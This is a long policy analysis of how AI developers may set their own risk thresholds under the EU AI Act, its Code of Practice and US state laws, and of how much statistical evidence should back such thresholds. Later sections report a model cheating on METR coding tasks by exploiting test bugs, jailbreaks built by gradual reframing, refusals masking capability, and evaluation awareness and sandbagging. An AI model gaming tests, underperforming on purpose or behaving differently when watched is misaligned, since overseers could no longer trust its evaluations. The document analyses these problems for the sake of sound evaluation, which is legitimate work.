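A company whose model stays in the systemic-risk category still has some choice over how to meet its duties. Companies usually demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements the Act, uses the Code to assess the companies that sign it. Under Article 55(2) of the Act, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

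The Act lets a company propose different methods, but the company still has to evaluate its model and reduce the risks. For example, if it thinks the Code's approach to testing suits chatbots better than its own system for automating laboratory work, it could design other tests and explain why they reveal the same dangers. It could also propose a different limit on risk, but the Act contains no figure to compare that limit with, so the Commission would have to judge for itself whether the limit is adequate.

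A recital in the Code provides a possible standard. It says that if a company can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by a more efficient method, others should consider adopting that method. The recital is about companies that have signed the Code, but the same test would be reasonable for those that haven't. Under this test, a developer could replace an expensive safeguard with a cheaper one that works as well, but it could not offer less protection on the grounds that the risk seems tolerable.

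A company that signs the Code can still be challenged, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence that the company has complied with the Act.

### Writing one's own limits

The Code gives developers the most freedom in Commitment 4, under which each company writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 sets the rules for those criteria. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches its highest tier therefore has to add a new one.

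The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this ensures that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must also include a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its capabilities, or users find ways around the safeguards.

Suppose a company sets a tier at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and its model scores 55%. If better tools typically add eight points within a few months of release, the company should expect a score of 63% and treat the model as having reached the tier. Without that margin, it would release the model as below the tier and might find it above the tier a few months later. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, so another company could add three points instead of eight, treat the same model as below the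 tier, and release it.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before proceeding. It may have to add safeguards and hold back, restrict or recall the model, and it must then assess the risks again. This is stricter than many voluntary policies because it covers development and internal use as well as public release.

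Neither measure specifies how much risk is too much. A signatory could set its limit for biological weapons at the level of a human expert, well above the limit Raman and colleagues recommend. Measure 4.1 would require the company to justify this choice, but not to compare it with their recommendation or anyone else's. Signatories must describe whether and by what process input from governments and other outsiders affects their decisions to proceed, but a company can answer that there is no such input.

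The main check is therefore the justification, which the company sends to the AI Office in a report on each model. Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and how large the safety margins are, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This list is especially useful when a company has chosen a weaker threshold. For instance, a developer that relies on its filters might have to state that its justification no longer holds if attackers start getting past them more than a certain share of the time. If that happens, the developer must update the report and will find it harder to argue that the change does not matter.

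The AI Office does not have to approve the justification before release. A company must provide the report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding without delay. For a first model, the company must finalise its general framework, which contains its criteria, at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days, which gives officials roughly a week to read it. They can challenge a weak threshold, but the model may already be in use when they do.

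A company can also change its criteria later. The Code requires the company to record how and why it changed them, and requires a yearly review that covers any failures to follow the framework. The AI Office can therefore see when a company has loosened a limit and what reason it gave.

### Comparing a new model with an older one

The Code has a lighter procedure for models that are no more dangerous than one already assessed. After a developer has taken a large model through the full process, repeating all the work for a smaller, cheaper version would cost a lot and probably reveal little. If the new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, the developer does not need independent evaluators to test it for that risk.

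The older model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions. It must have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment, with a report sent to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

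The new model has to meet three more:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, both for general ability and for the dangerous ability in question. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk has increased.

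The comparison applies to one risk at a time. In the example, the smaller model might score lower than the large one on biology but higher on hacking, because the developer trained it on more computer code. The developer could then skip outside testing for biological risk but not for cyber risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

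This is a kind of marginal-risk argument, but with firmer evidence than most. Under the Code, a developer is assumed to know enough about its own models, but it is assumed to know enough about another company's model only if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. A competitor's closed model would rarely qualify, so the rule avoids much of the guesswork that Williams and colleagues object to in comparisons between companies.

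Letting a model qualify by comparison with a reference model has two weaknesses. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having completed the full assessment, so a poor decision from that time could carry over to later models. The allowance for minor increases could also add up if a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one, since each could be slightly more capable than the last. It is unclear whether the Code allows this, because it otherwise requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment, and a model that qualified by comparison may have skipped parts of it. The AI Office could prevent this accumulation by requiring every comparison to be with a fully assessed model.

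### Security for models that trail a public one

The Code's other comparison concerns model theft. Under Commitment 6, companies must protect a model from unauthorised access unless it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is probably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

The exemption covers only security. A company that qualifies must still filter dangerous requests and take other safety measures where the risk calls for them. The models most worth stealing are not exempt, because a model that matches or surpasses the best public one does not qualify.

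But the exemption depends on an overall judgement of capability, whereas the "similarly safe or safer" rule applies to each risk separately. A model might be worse than a public one at mathematics, coding and languages but better at designing proteins, and a thief interested in biological weapons would still want it. The Code does not specify how to treat a mixed result. A careful developer would claim the exemption only if its model was less capable than a single public model in every dangerous field.

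Once a company publishes the parameters of a powerful model, signatories can stop protecting any weaker model of their own, even if the published model is unsafe or publishing it was a mistake. In this case, EU rules accept the argument that a competitor has already created the risk, but only when the competitor's model is public.

Companies whose models do not qualify have some flexibility too. The Code lists security measures and the objective of each. One measure is to encrypt stored parameters and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip, to prevent unauthorised access. Under Measure 6.2, a company may use a different method if that method achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution in its report. This resembles a nuclear operator's site-specific reasoning, because the best method may depend on how the company has built its data centres.

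### California and New York

American states have mostly avoided disputes about thresholds by not setting any for acceptable risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. In the framework, a developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities and how it incorporates national and international standards. The law does not dictate those thresholds or require a developer to adopt any that an outside body recommends. SB 53's own thresholds only determine which developers and models it covers.

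The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. *Trust but Verify*, a longer Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning. Regulating too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce better evidence in the meantime. It relies on companies to design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then have the power to verify their claims.

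Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check that they keep them, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable to the law, but they too want California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. The two accounts are compatible, because a state can have the power to verify a company's claims without yet having the means to do it routinely.

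If the law holds a company to the threshold it has published, a strict threshold creates more legal risk than a loose one, even with perfect verification. Suppose one developer promises to stop at substantial uplift and another at expert level, and both release models that fall between those limits. Only the first has broken its commitment, although the public faces the same danger from both. A company worried about enforcement therefore has a reason to publish a looser limit than it intends to follow. Disclosure partly counters this incentive, because researchers can compare the published limits and criticise the weakest.

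New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new requirements. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with California's and Illinois's laws and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues say California's law, SB 53, inspired the other two. These descriptions suggest that New York also lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. Illinois, however, will add yearly independent audits from 2028.

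AI safety laws have largely adopted the developers' own approach, in which each company writes its own thresholds, partly because that was what legislators could pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. It also finds that safety frameworks recur in American and foreign legislation.

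California may change course under recommendations that its governor, Gavin Newsom, released on 18 November 2026. The state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Such a cap would be a prohibition, unlike the EU's compute threshold. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* explains that the cap could limit the computing power a company devotes to AI-run research.

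None of this is law yet. Wiblin reports that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. If California sets baseline standards, it will have to decide whether a developer can seek an exception, who has to prove the case, and whether the developer must comply while it waits. The EU has answered those questions for its compute threshold.

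### Which routes allow more risk

The legal routes fall into three groups, which differ in what the developer has to show and who has to be convinced.

| Route | Where it exists | What the developer must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting a presumption | Article 52(2) of the AI Act | The model exceptionally presents no systemic risk | The Commission, while the duties continue to apply |
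| Showing equivalence | Article 55(2); the Code's rules on similar models and substitute security measures | Another method is adequate, or the model is no riskier than an assessed one | The Commission under Article 55(2); under the Code, the developer first, with reasons reported to the AI Office |
| Setting and disclosing one's own criteria | Commitment 4 of the Code; SB 53 | Under the Code, why the risk is acceptable; under SB 53, what its thresholds are and how it uses outside standards | The developer, subject to later enforcement |

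A developer can use the security exemption to protect its model less by showing only that the model is less capable than a public one, so the exemption does not fit neatly into any of these groups.

A developer that rebuts the presumption shows that its model does not belong in the regulated category, but does not get a looser limit on risk. Equivalence, properly applied, lets a developer change how it provides protection while keeping the amount the same. A developer that wants to accept more risk than an outside body recommends will therefore usually have to rely on criteria it wrote itself, and in those cases no official has to agree before the model goes on sale.

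## How strong the developer's evidence must be

A developer that writes its own criteria also decides how much evidence is enough to show it has met them. Two companies can adopt the same limit, yet one may run a large trial while the other relies on a small trial that turned out well by chance. Disputes over thresholds are therefore partly about who has to prove what and how much doubt is acceptable.

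### Finding no danger and showing there is none

Suppose ten people with no laboratory experience attempt a difficult procedure with a model's help, and all ten fail. We would expect this if the model were useless, but if it gave each person a 10% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 35% of the time. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a harmless model from one that would help 100 of every 1,000 people succeed.

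An inconclusive test like this does not justify moving an external limit. A developer that wants to exceed the limit needs evidence that the danger is small, not just a failure to find it. Raman and colleagues recommend an "affirmative safety approach", in which the developer must show that its model is safe. A practical reason for this is that the developer chooses the tests and gains from the release. If inconclusive evidence were enough, the companies that tested least would find it easiest to justify a weaker threshold.

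A developer can show, with a stated degree of confidence, that a danger is below the limit. It would be unreasonable to ask for proof that the danger is zero, since no test can provide it.

### The estimate or the upper end

A developer can compare the threshold with either the mean estimate of uplift or the upper end of the confidence interval. Raman and colleagues say the choice may depend on how the assessment is designed, but they also advise collecting more data whenever the interval overlaps the threshold, which in effect favours using the upper end.

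The rules differ most for a model close to the limit. If a model's true uplift is exactly at the limit, an unbiased trial's estimate will fall below it about half the time, however many people take part, and the mean rule would then clear the model. A rule that requires the upper end of a 95% interval to fall below the limit would clear it only about 2.5% of the time.

The rules also give developers different incentives. Under the mean rule, a developer gains nothing by running a larger trial, and if its model is over the limit, a small trial gives it a better chance of passing by luck. Under the upper-end rule, a small trial makes passing harder because it produces a wide interval. In the earlier example, the limit was 10 percentage points and the interval ran from 1 to 13 around an average of 7. To bring the upper end below 10 with the same average, the developer would have to cut the interval's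 width by more than half. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so this would take more than four times as many people.

Companies can also mislead themselves with an ordinary significance test, which looks for evidence against the assumption that the model makes no difference. A small trial will often find no significant difference even when the model helps a good deal. When a developer wants to deviate from an external standard, the test should start from the assumption that the uplift is at or above the limit, and the developer should have to produce evidence against that.

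### A trial with 153 novices

The choice of rule would have decided the outcome of a real trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work that could also serve a weapons programme. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial.

They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

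Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a physical laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a type common in gene therapy that is not known to cause disease. Staff gave them a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

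The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

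The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI assistance makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result's interval has the same upper end by coincidence.

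Suppose an outside body had set the limit at a twofold increase in success.

| Measure | Estimated ratio | 95% interval | Estimate below 2? | Upper end below 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Yes | No |
| Completing the core tasks, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Yes | No |
| Succeeding at a typical task, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Yes | No |

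On each of these measures, a developer could call the models safe under the mean rule but not under the upper-end rule. The published interval for a typical task implies roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true increase is more than twofold. This assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the 85.5% probability of any benefit that Hong and colleagues report. With the same estimate, the trial would have needed about three times as many participants to bring the upper end below two, and possibly more, because extra participants would not remove the part of the uncertainty that comes from differences between tasks.

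Whether a result passes can also depend on whether the limit is a ratio or a number of percentage points. If the limit had been 10 percentage points instead of a doubling, the main result would have passed under both rules. The AI group did 1.4 points worse, and a rough calculation puts the upper end of the interval at about 7 points better. When few people succeed without help, even a doubling adds only a few points. A developer that chose the unit after seeing the results could choose the one that let it pass.

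The choice of outcome can also hide uplift. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and people with AI models were more likely than the internet group to reach each of them except one. 68.8% of the people with AI models grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A threshold based only on completing the whole sequence would not count this progress, although someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve.

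### What the trial can't show about later models

Hong and colleagues tested the models of mid-2025, and participants got access to GPT-5 only about six weeks into the eight-week study. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the assembly task, so a later model without this weakness could change the results substantially. Hong and colleagues say that newer biology systems already make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at working with the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and four hours of training may not have taught participants how to get the most from the models. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

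Other features of the trial make real attacks look easier than they are. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. So the trial does not show how often a novice would fail to get the materials for a weapon, an estimate that Raman and colleagues also lacked.

A developer releasing a model in late 2026 can therefore cite the trial as evidence that high scores on biology tests do not translate directly into success in the lab. To use 2.62 as an upper limit for its own model, it would have to show that the model, its tools and its users are no more capable than those in the trial.

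### Clean test results and the rule of three

Safeguards pose a different statistical problem because a test of a good filter may record no failures. If a filter fails with probability p on each request, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

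After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one of those 3,000 fails, the rate could be as high as about 0.16%, and the developer would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to show that it is below 0.1%.

In the earlier invented example, the filters had to stop about 99% of requests once each attacker could try ten rewordings. A developer could support a claim that its filters meet this requirement with 300 trials and no failures. But a filter that lets through one request in 200, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of passing that test. A developer that is confident in its filter should therefore plan a larger test and decide in advance how many failures it can accept.

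Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers of protection gives the combined rate only if the layers fail independently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm. Sixty trials without a miss support the claim that a layer misses no more than 5% of attacks. If two such layers failed independently, they would together miss no more than 0.25%, a figure that would take about 1,200 trials without a miss to support directly. But if the same way of disguising an attack gets past both layers, the combined rate could be as high as 5%, so the developer has to test the layers together to know the actual rate.

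### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the test requests resemble the ones the system will face. Attackers undermine both assumptions. They try a different approach when the model refuses, and they can repeat and publish a method that succeeds. A method that succeeds once in 10,000 randomly sampled requests may work nearly every time for people who know it.

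Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that a model may answer safely at first and then give harmful information after a user gradually changes the context or keeps reframing the request. The article also cites a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in practice. A developer could run 3,000 single prompts without a failure and still learn little about how the model behaves in an hour-long conversation.

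A large number of prompts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If testers produce 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 requests, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would put the ceiling near 10% instead of 0.1%.

Methods from traditional safety engineering do not fully solve this. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use under specified conditions, not from adversarial use. An aircraft's flaws do not change in response to inspection, but attackers respond to a developer's defences, and a model that recognises when it is being tested might respond to the test.

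A developer can instead ask skilled people to break its safeguards, let them adapt their attacks, and report how much effort it took. It might find, for example, that experts failed to get through in 500 hours. Nobody can convert that into a percentage of attacks stopped, but it supports the more relevant claim that the safeguards would stop real attackers, provided the developer can show that those attackers will have less skill, time or computing power than the testers. OpenAI does something similar for containment, using teams of its strongest models to try to escape the isolated systems in which it trains them.

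### Leaving room for error

A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people or prompts. The margin of safety has to cover the rest, such as better tools after release. If a twofold increase is dangerous and a developer expects better tools to raise its model's measured uplift by a quarter, it should act at a 1.6-fold increase (2 ÷ 1.25), so the upper end of the interval has to be below 1.6 rather than 2.

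Using both an upper-end estimate and a margin doesn't count the same caution twice, as long as each covers a different source of error. But an external threshold usually includes a margin already, and a developer can make a legitimate case for a weaker threshold if part of that margin is no longer needed. Raman and colleagues themselves want thresholds to change in response to rigorous assessments. If part of a margin exists because nobody knew how often novices could obtain materials, a developer with good data on this could argue for removing that part, but the data wouldn't justify removing the part that allows for improvements in tools.

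A developer can check how much margin for error it has with a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under different assumptions. In the invented example, a filter that stops 95% of attempts kept the expected harm to half the limit. If the number of attempts, the uplift or the share of attempts that gets through is double the estimate, the harm reaches exactly the limit. If two of them are double, the harm is twice the limit, and if all three are, it is four times the limit. A developer that changed only one assumption at a time would miss these combinations and wrongly conclude that its case always holds.

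Hong and colleagues checked their own analysis in this way. Their alternative statistical models gave similar pooled estimates but different results for individual tasks. The AI group's advantage at growing cells was statistically significant when they counted only people who attended nearly all the sessions, but not when they counted everyone. A developer that reported only one of these results would mislead readers.

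Setting criteria before the test prevents a developer from choosing the analysis it prefers. If the limit had been a 2.5-fold increase, the upper end of the estimate for the core tasks would have passed in the pooled model, at 2.35, and failed in the observed data, at 2.62. A developer that chose its analysis afterwards could pick the pooled model and give a respectable statistical reason for it.

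Hong and colleagues registered the design of their trial before the participants began and the analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. They changed one criterion after the study ended, cutting the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They still did not know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the change to favour a particular result. They designed the pooled analysis later, after few people had completed the tasks, and they say so. That analysis is useful evidence, but a developer should not justify a deviation with an analysis of this kind alone.

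Enlarging an inconclusive trial is sensible, but the developer should plan it beforehand. A model exactly at the limit passes the upper-end rule 2.5% of the time in a single trial. If the developer keeps adding participants, checks the interval at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the model passes, the chance rises to about 7%. The developer can avoid this increase by fixing the number of checks in advance and using a stricter interval at each one.

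### Safety cases

A developer can bring this evidence together in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes as a report that gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. In the invented example, the main claim is that the model will cause fewer than 0.02 extra successes a year. It depends on three others: that no more than 20 people a year will try, that the model adds no more than one percentage point to each person's chance of success, and that the safeguards stop at least 95% of attempts. The developer can support the second claim with a trial and the third with adversarial testing, but it probably doesn't have the intelligence about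 attackers needed to support the first. A safety case makes this gap obvious, while a list of good test results could conceal it.

The developer also has to define the system's boundary. Long explains that engineers draw this boundary around the parts the designer is responsible for, and that drawing it too narrowly leaves some risks out of the argument. If a developer includes the model and its filters but not the servers that store the weights, it doesn't have to show that the weights are protected from theft. Work on a safety case begins at the start of development and continues until the company retires the system, so work on a safety case for a deviation should continue after release.

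OpenAI has moved towards this approach. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI would like the documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

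According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should, for example, track whether a model recognises tests and set levels at which this would block further progress. They should also keep unalterable records of what AI agents do and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, where developers make many of the arguments for weaker thresholds. However, OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before internal use and again before release.

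In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted the September proposal would necessarily be enough, but thought full implementation would put the industry far ahead of current practice. Safety specialists have broader doubts about the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds significant limitations in existing work on safety cases for frontier AI. Long argues that it is unclear whether the engineering methods work for advanced AI at all. A safety case specifies the conditions in which a system is safe, which is much harder to do for a model that people can use for almost anything than for a braking system. A well-organised safety case can still rest on weak evidence, so producing one should not be enough to earn a developer a looser limit.

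### The case for acting on rough evidence

Few developers could meet all these demands today, and some people think insisting on them would be a mistake. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI risk management could take decades to mature. Nuclear engineers assess a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core, and drug companies measure health effects they define in advance. AI could cause many more kinds of harm, and some of the evidence may be impossible to get until dangerous models exist.

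Karnofsky therefore wants companies to develop safety policies like products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. He thinks critics should focus less on the policies' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. Companies might make no commitments if they had to justify each one fully first.

The speed of AI development supports part of his argument. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, after companies had released more capable models. A developer that repeated the trial for each new model would have to delay every release for months or rely on results from an older model. External thresholds also rest on incomplete evidence. Raman and colleagues aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, so a developer can fairly ask why its own evidence should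 meet a higher standard.

How strong the developer's evidence must be depends on what happens if each side is wrong. A threshold that is too strict delays a product and its benefits, which may include medical research or better computer security, but the outside body can relax it later. A threshold that is too loose could contribute to a catastrophe, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if it has published the weights. Karnofsky argues for introducing protections before anyone can fully justify them, but that argument gives much less support to removing protections without justification.

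Relying on iteration has also proved risky in the two years since Karnofsky wrote. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage risk. A developer therefore cannot assume it will improve its safeguards in time to make up for a limit it has already loosened, though the finding could also mean that companies should have iterated faster, as Karnofsky wanted.

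Rough evidence can be enough for a small deviation that the developer can reverse. A company might give 50 vetted customers access for a month, monitor them closely, and use what it learns to plan a better trial. The evidence should come closer to the full standard as the decision becomes harder to reverse.

### What a deviation must show

A developer that wants to use a weaker threshold than an outside body recommends should be able to show that:

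- it fixed the limit, the baseline, the unit and the method of analysis before it saw the results;
- the upper end of the estimated risk, and not just the average, is below the proposed limit, with a margin for what the tests could not cover;
- skilled testers who could adapt tried to defeat the safeguards, and how much effort they spent;
- new evidence removes a specific uncertainty that made the external threshold strict;
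- the conclusion still holds if several assumptions are wrong at once;
- the evidence applies to the current model, with its present tools and users, and the developer will return to the stricter threshold if that changes.

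## Why a developer's test results can understate the risk

A larger sample makes a result more precise, but it does not correct a badly designed test. Testers may fail to bring out what a model can do, score its answers in a misleading way, or test it in conditions unlike those of real use. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Any of these problems can let a model that is over the limit pass even the upper-end rule, however many times the test is run.

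### One model, two scores

Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, can greatly change the model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. When its creators tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

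The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its models. These features preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The second set-up also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, so an attacker would not need a bigger budget to get the higher performance.

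ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but a test of hacking or biology could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company's limit were 80% and its model's scores split like Astra's. The company would rule out the dangerous capability if it used the first set-up, but would find the model far over the limit if it used the second. Adding more puzzles to the first test would only have made the estimate of about 63% more precise.

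The company might not notice that anything was wrong. As ARC Prize let Astra reason for longer with the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% to 54.8%, then 59.3%, then 62.7%. Because the gains were shrinking, a tester who saw only these figures could reasonably conclude that the model could not score much higher.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, since the harness lets it compare all companies' models under the same conditions. But a conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold has to hold for anyone who might use the model. So the developer needs to test with the best tools its users could have, including those in its own products.

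OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.6 for Astra on a different set of games. Because the gain varies this much, a developer has to try several good set-ups and use the highest score, rather than multiply the result from a weak set-up by a standard correction.

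### Refusals that look like ignorance

Safety training can also hide a model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI treats 80%, the score of a group of experts, as a warning level. Astra scored 63.33%, apparently well below that level.

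But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would have scored about 86% (38 of 44). Either adjustment puts the model over the threshold. The unadjusted score would be misleading as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability, because an attacker who gets past the refusals can use the knowledge the model withheld.

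A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for its highest biological threshold, which concerns help for experts designing new pathogens. On a test of predicting which cells a virus can enter, this version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42, both below the warning level of 0.75. But on a protein test with a warning level of 0.60, the version trained not to refuse scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. Testing both and using the higher score is therefore safer than assuming that the version trained not to refuse is always more capable.

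### How to score a model that cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

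GPT-5.6 Sol often got good scores by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs. The last column of the table compares the results with an invented limit of 100 hours.

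| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Compared with a limit of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Estimate and upper end both below |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Estimate below, upper end above |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Estimate above |

If cheating is counted as failure, the model would pass even the upper-end rule. But the interval leaves out the uncertainty about how to count cheating, which was much larger in this case.

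Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have done some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with software skills it may not have, although finding a hidden answer takes a skill that might matter in a cyberattack. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and the highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

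METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using other evidence is reasonable when one measure fails, but the time horizon result itself could not have shown that the model was below the threshold. A developer in this position should repair the tasks and run them again. If it lacks the time, it should publish the result under each scoring rule and treat the threshold as crossed if any plausible rule puts the model over it.

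### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would with a real user. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

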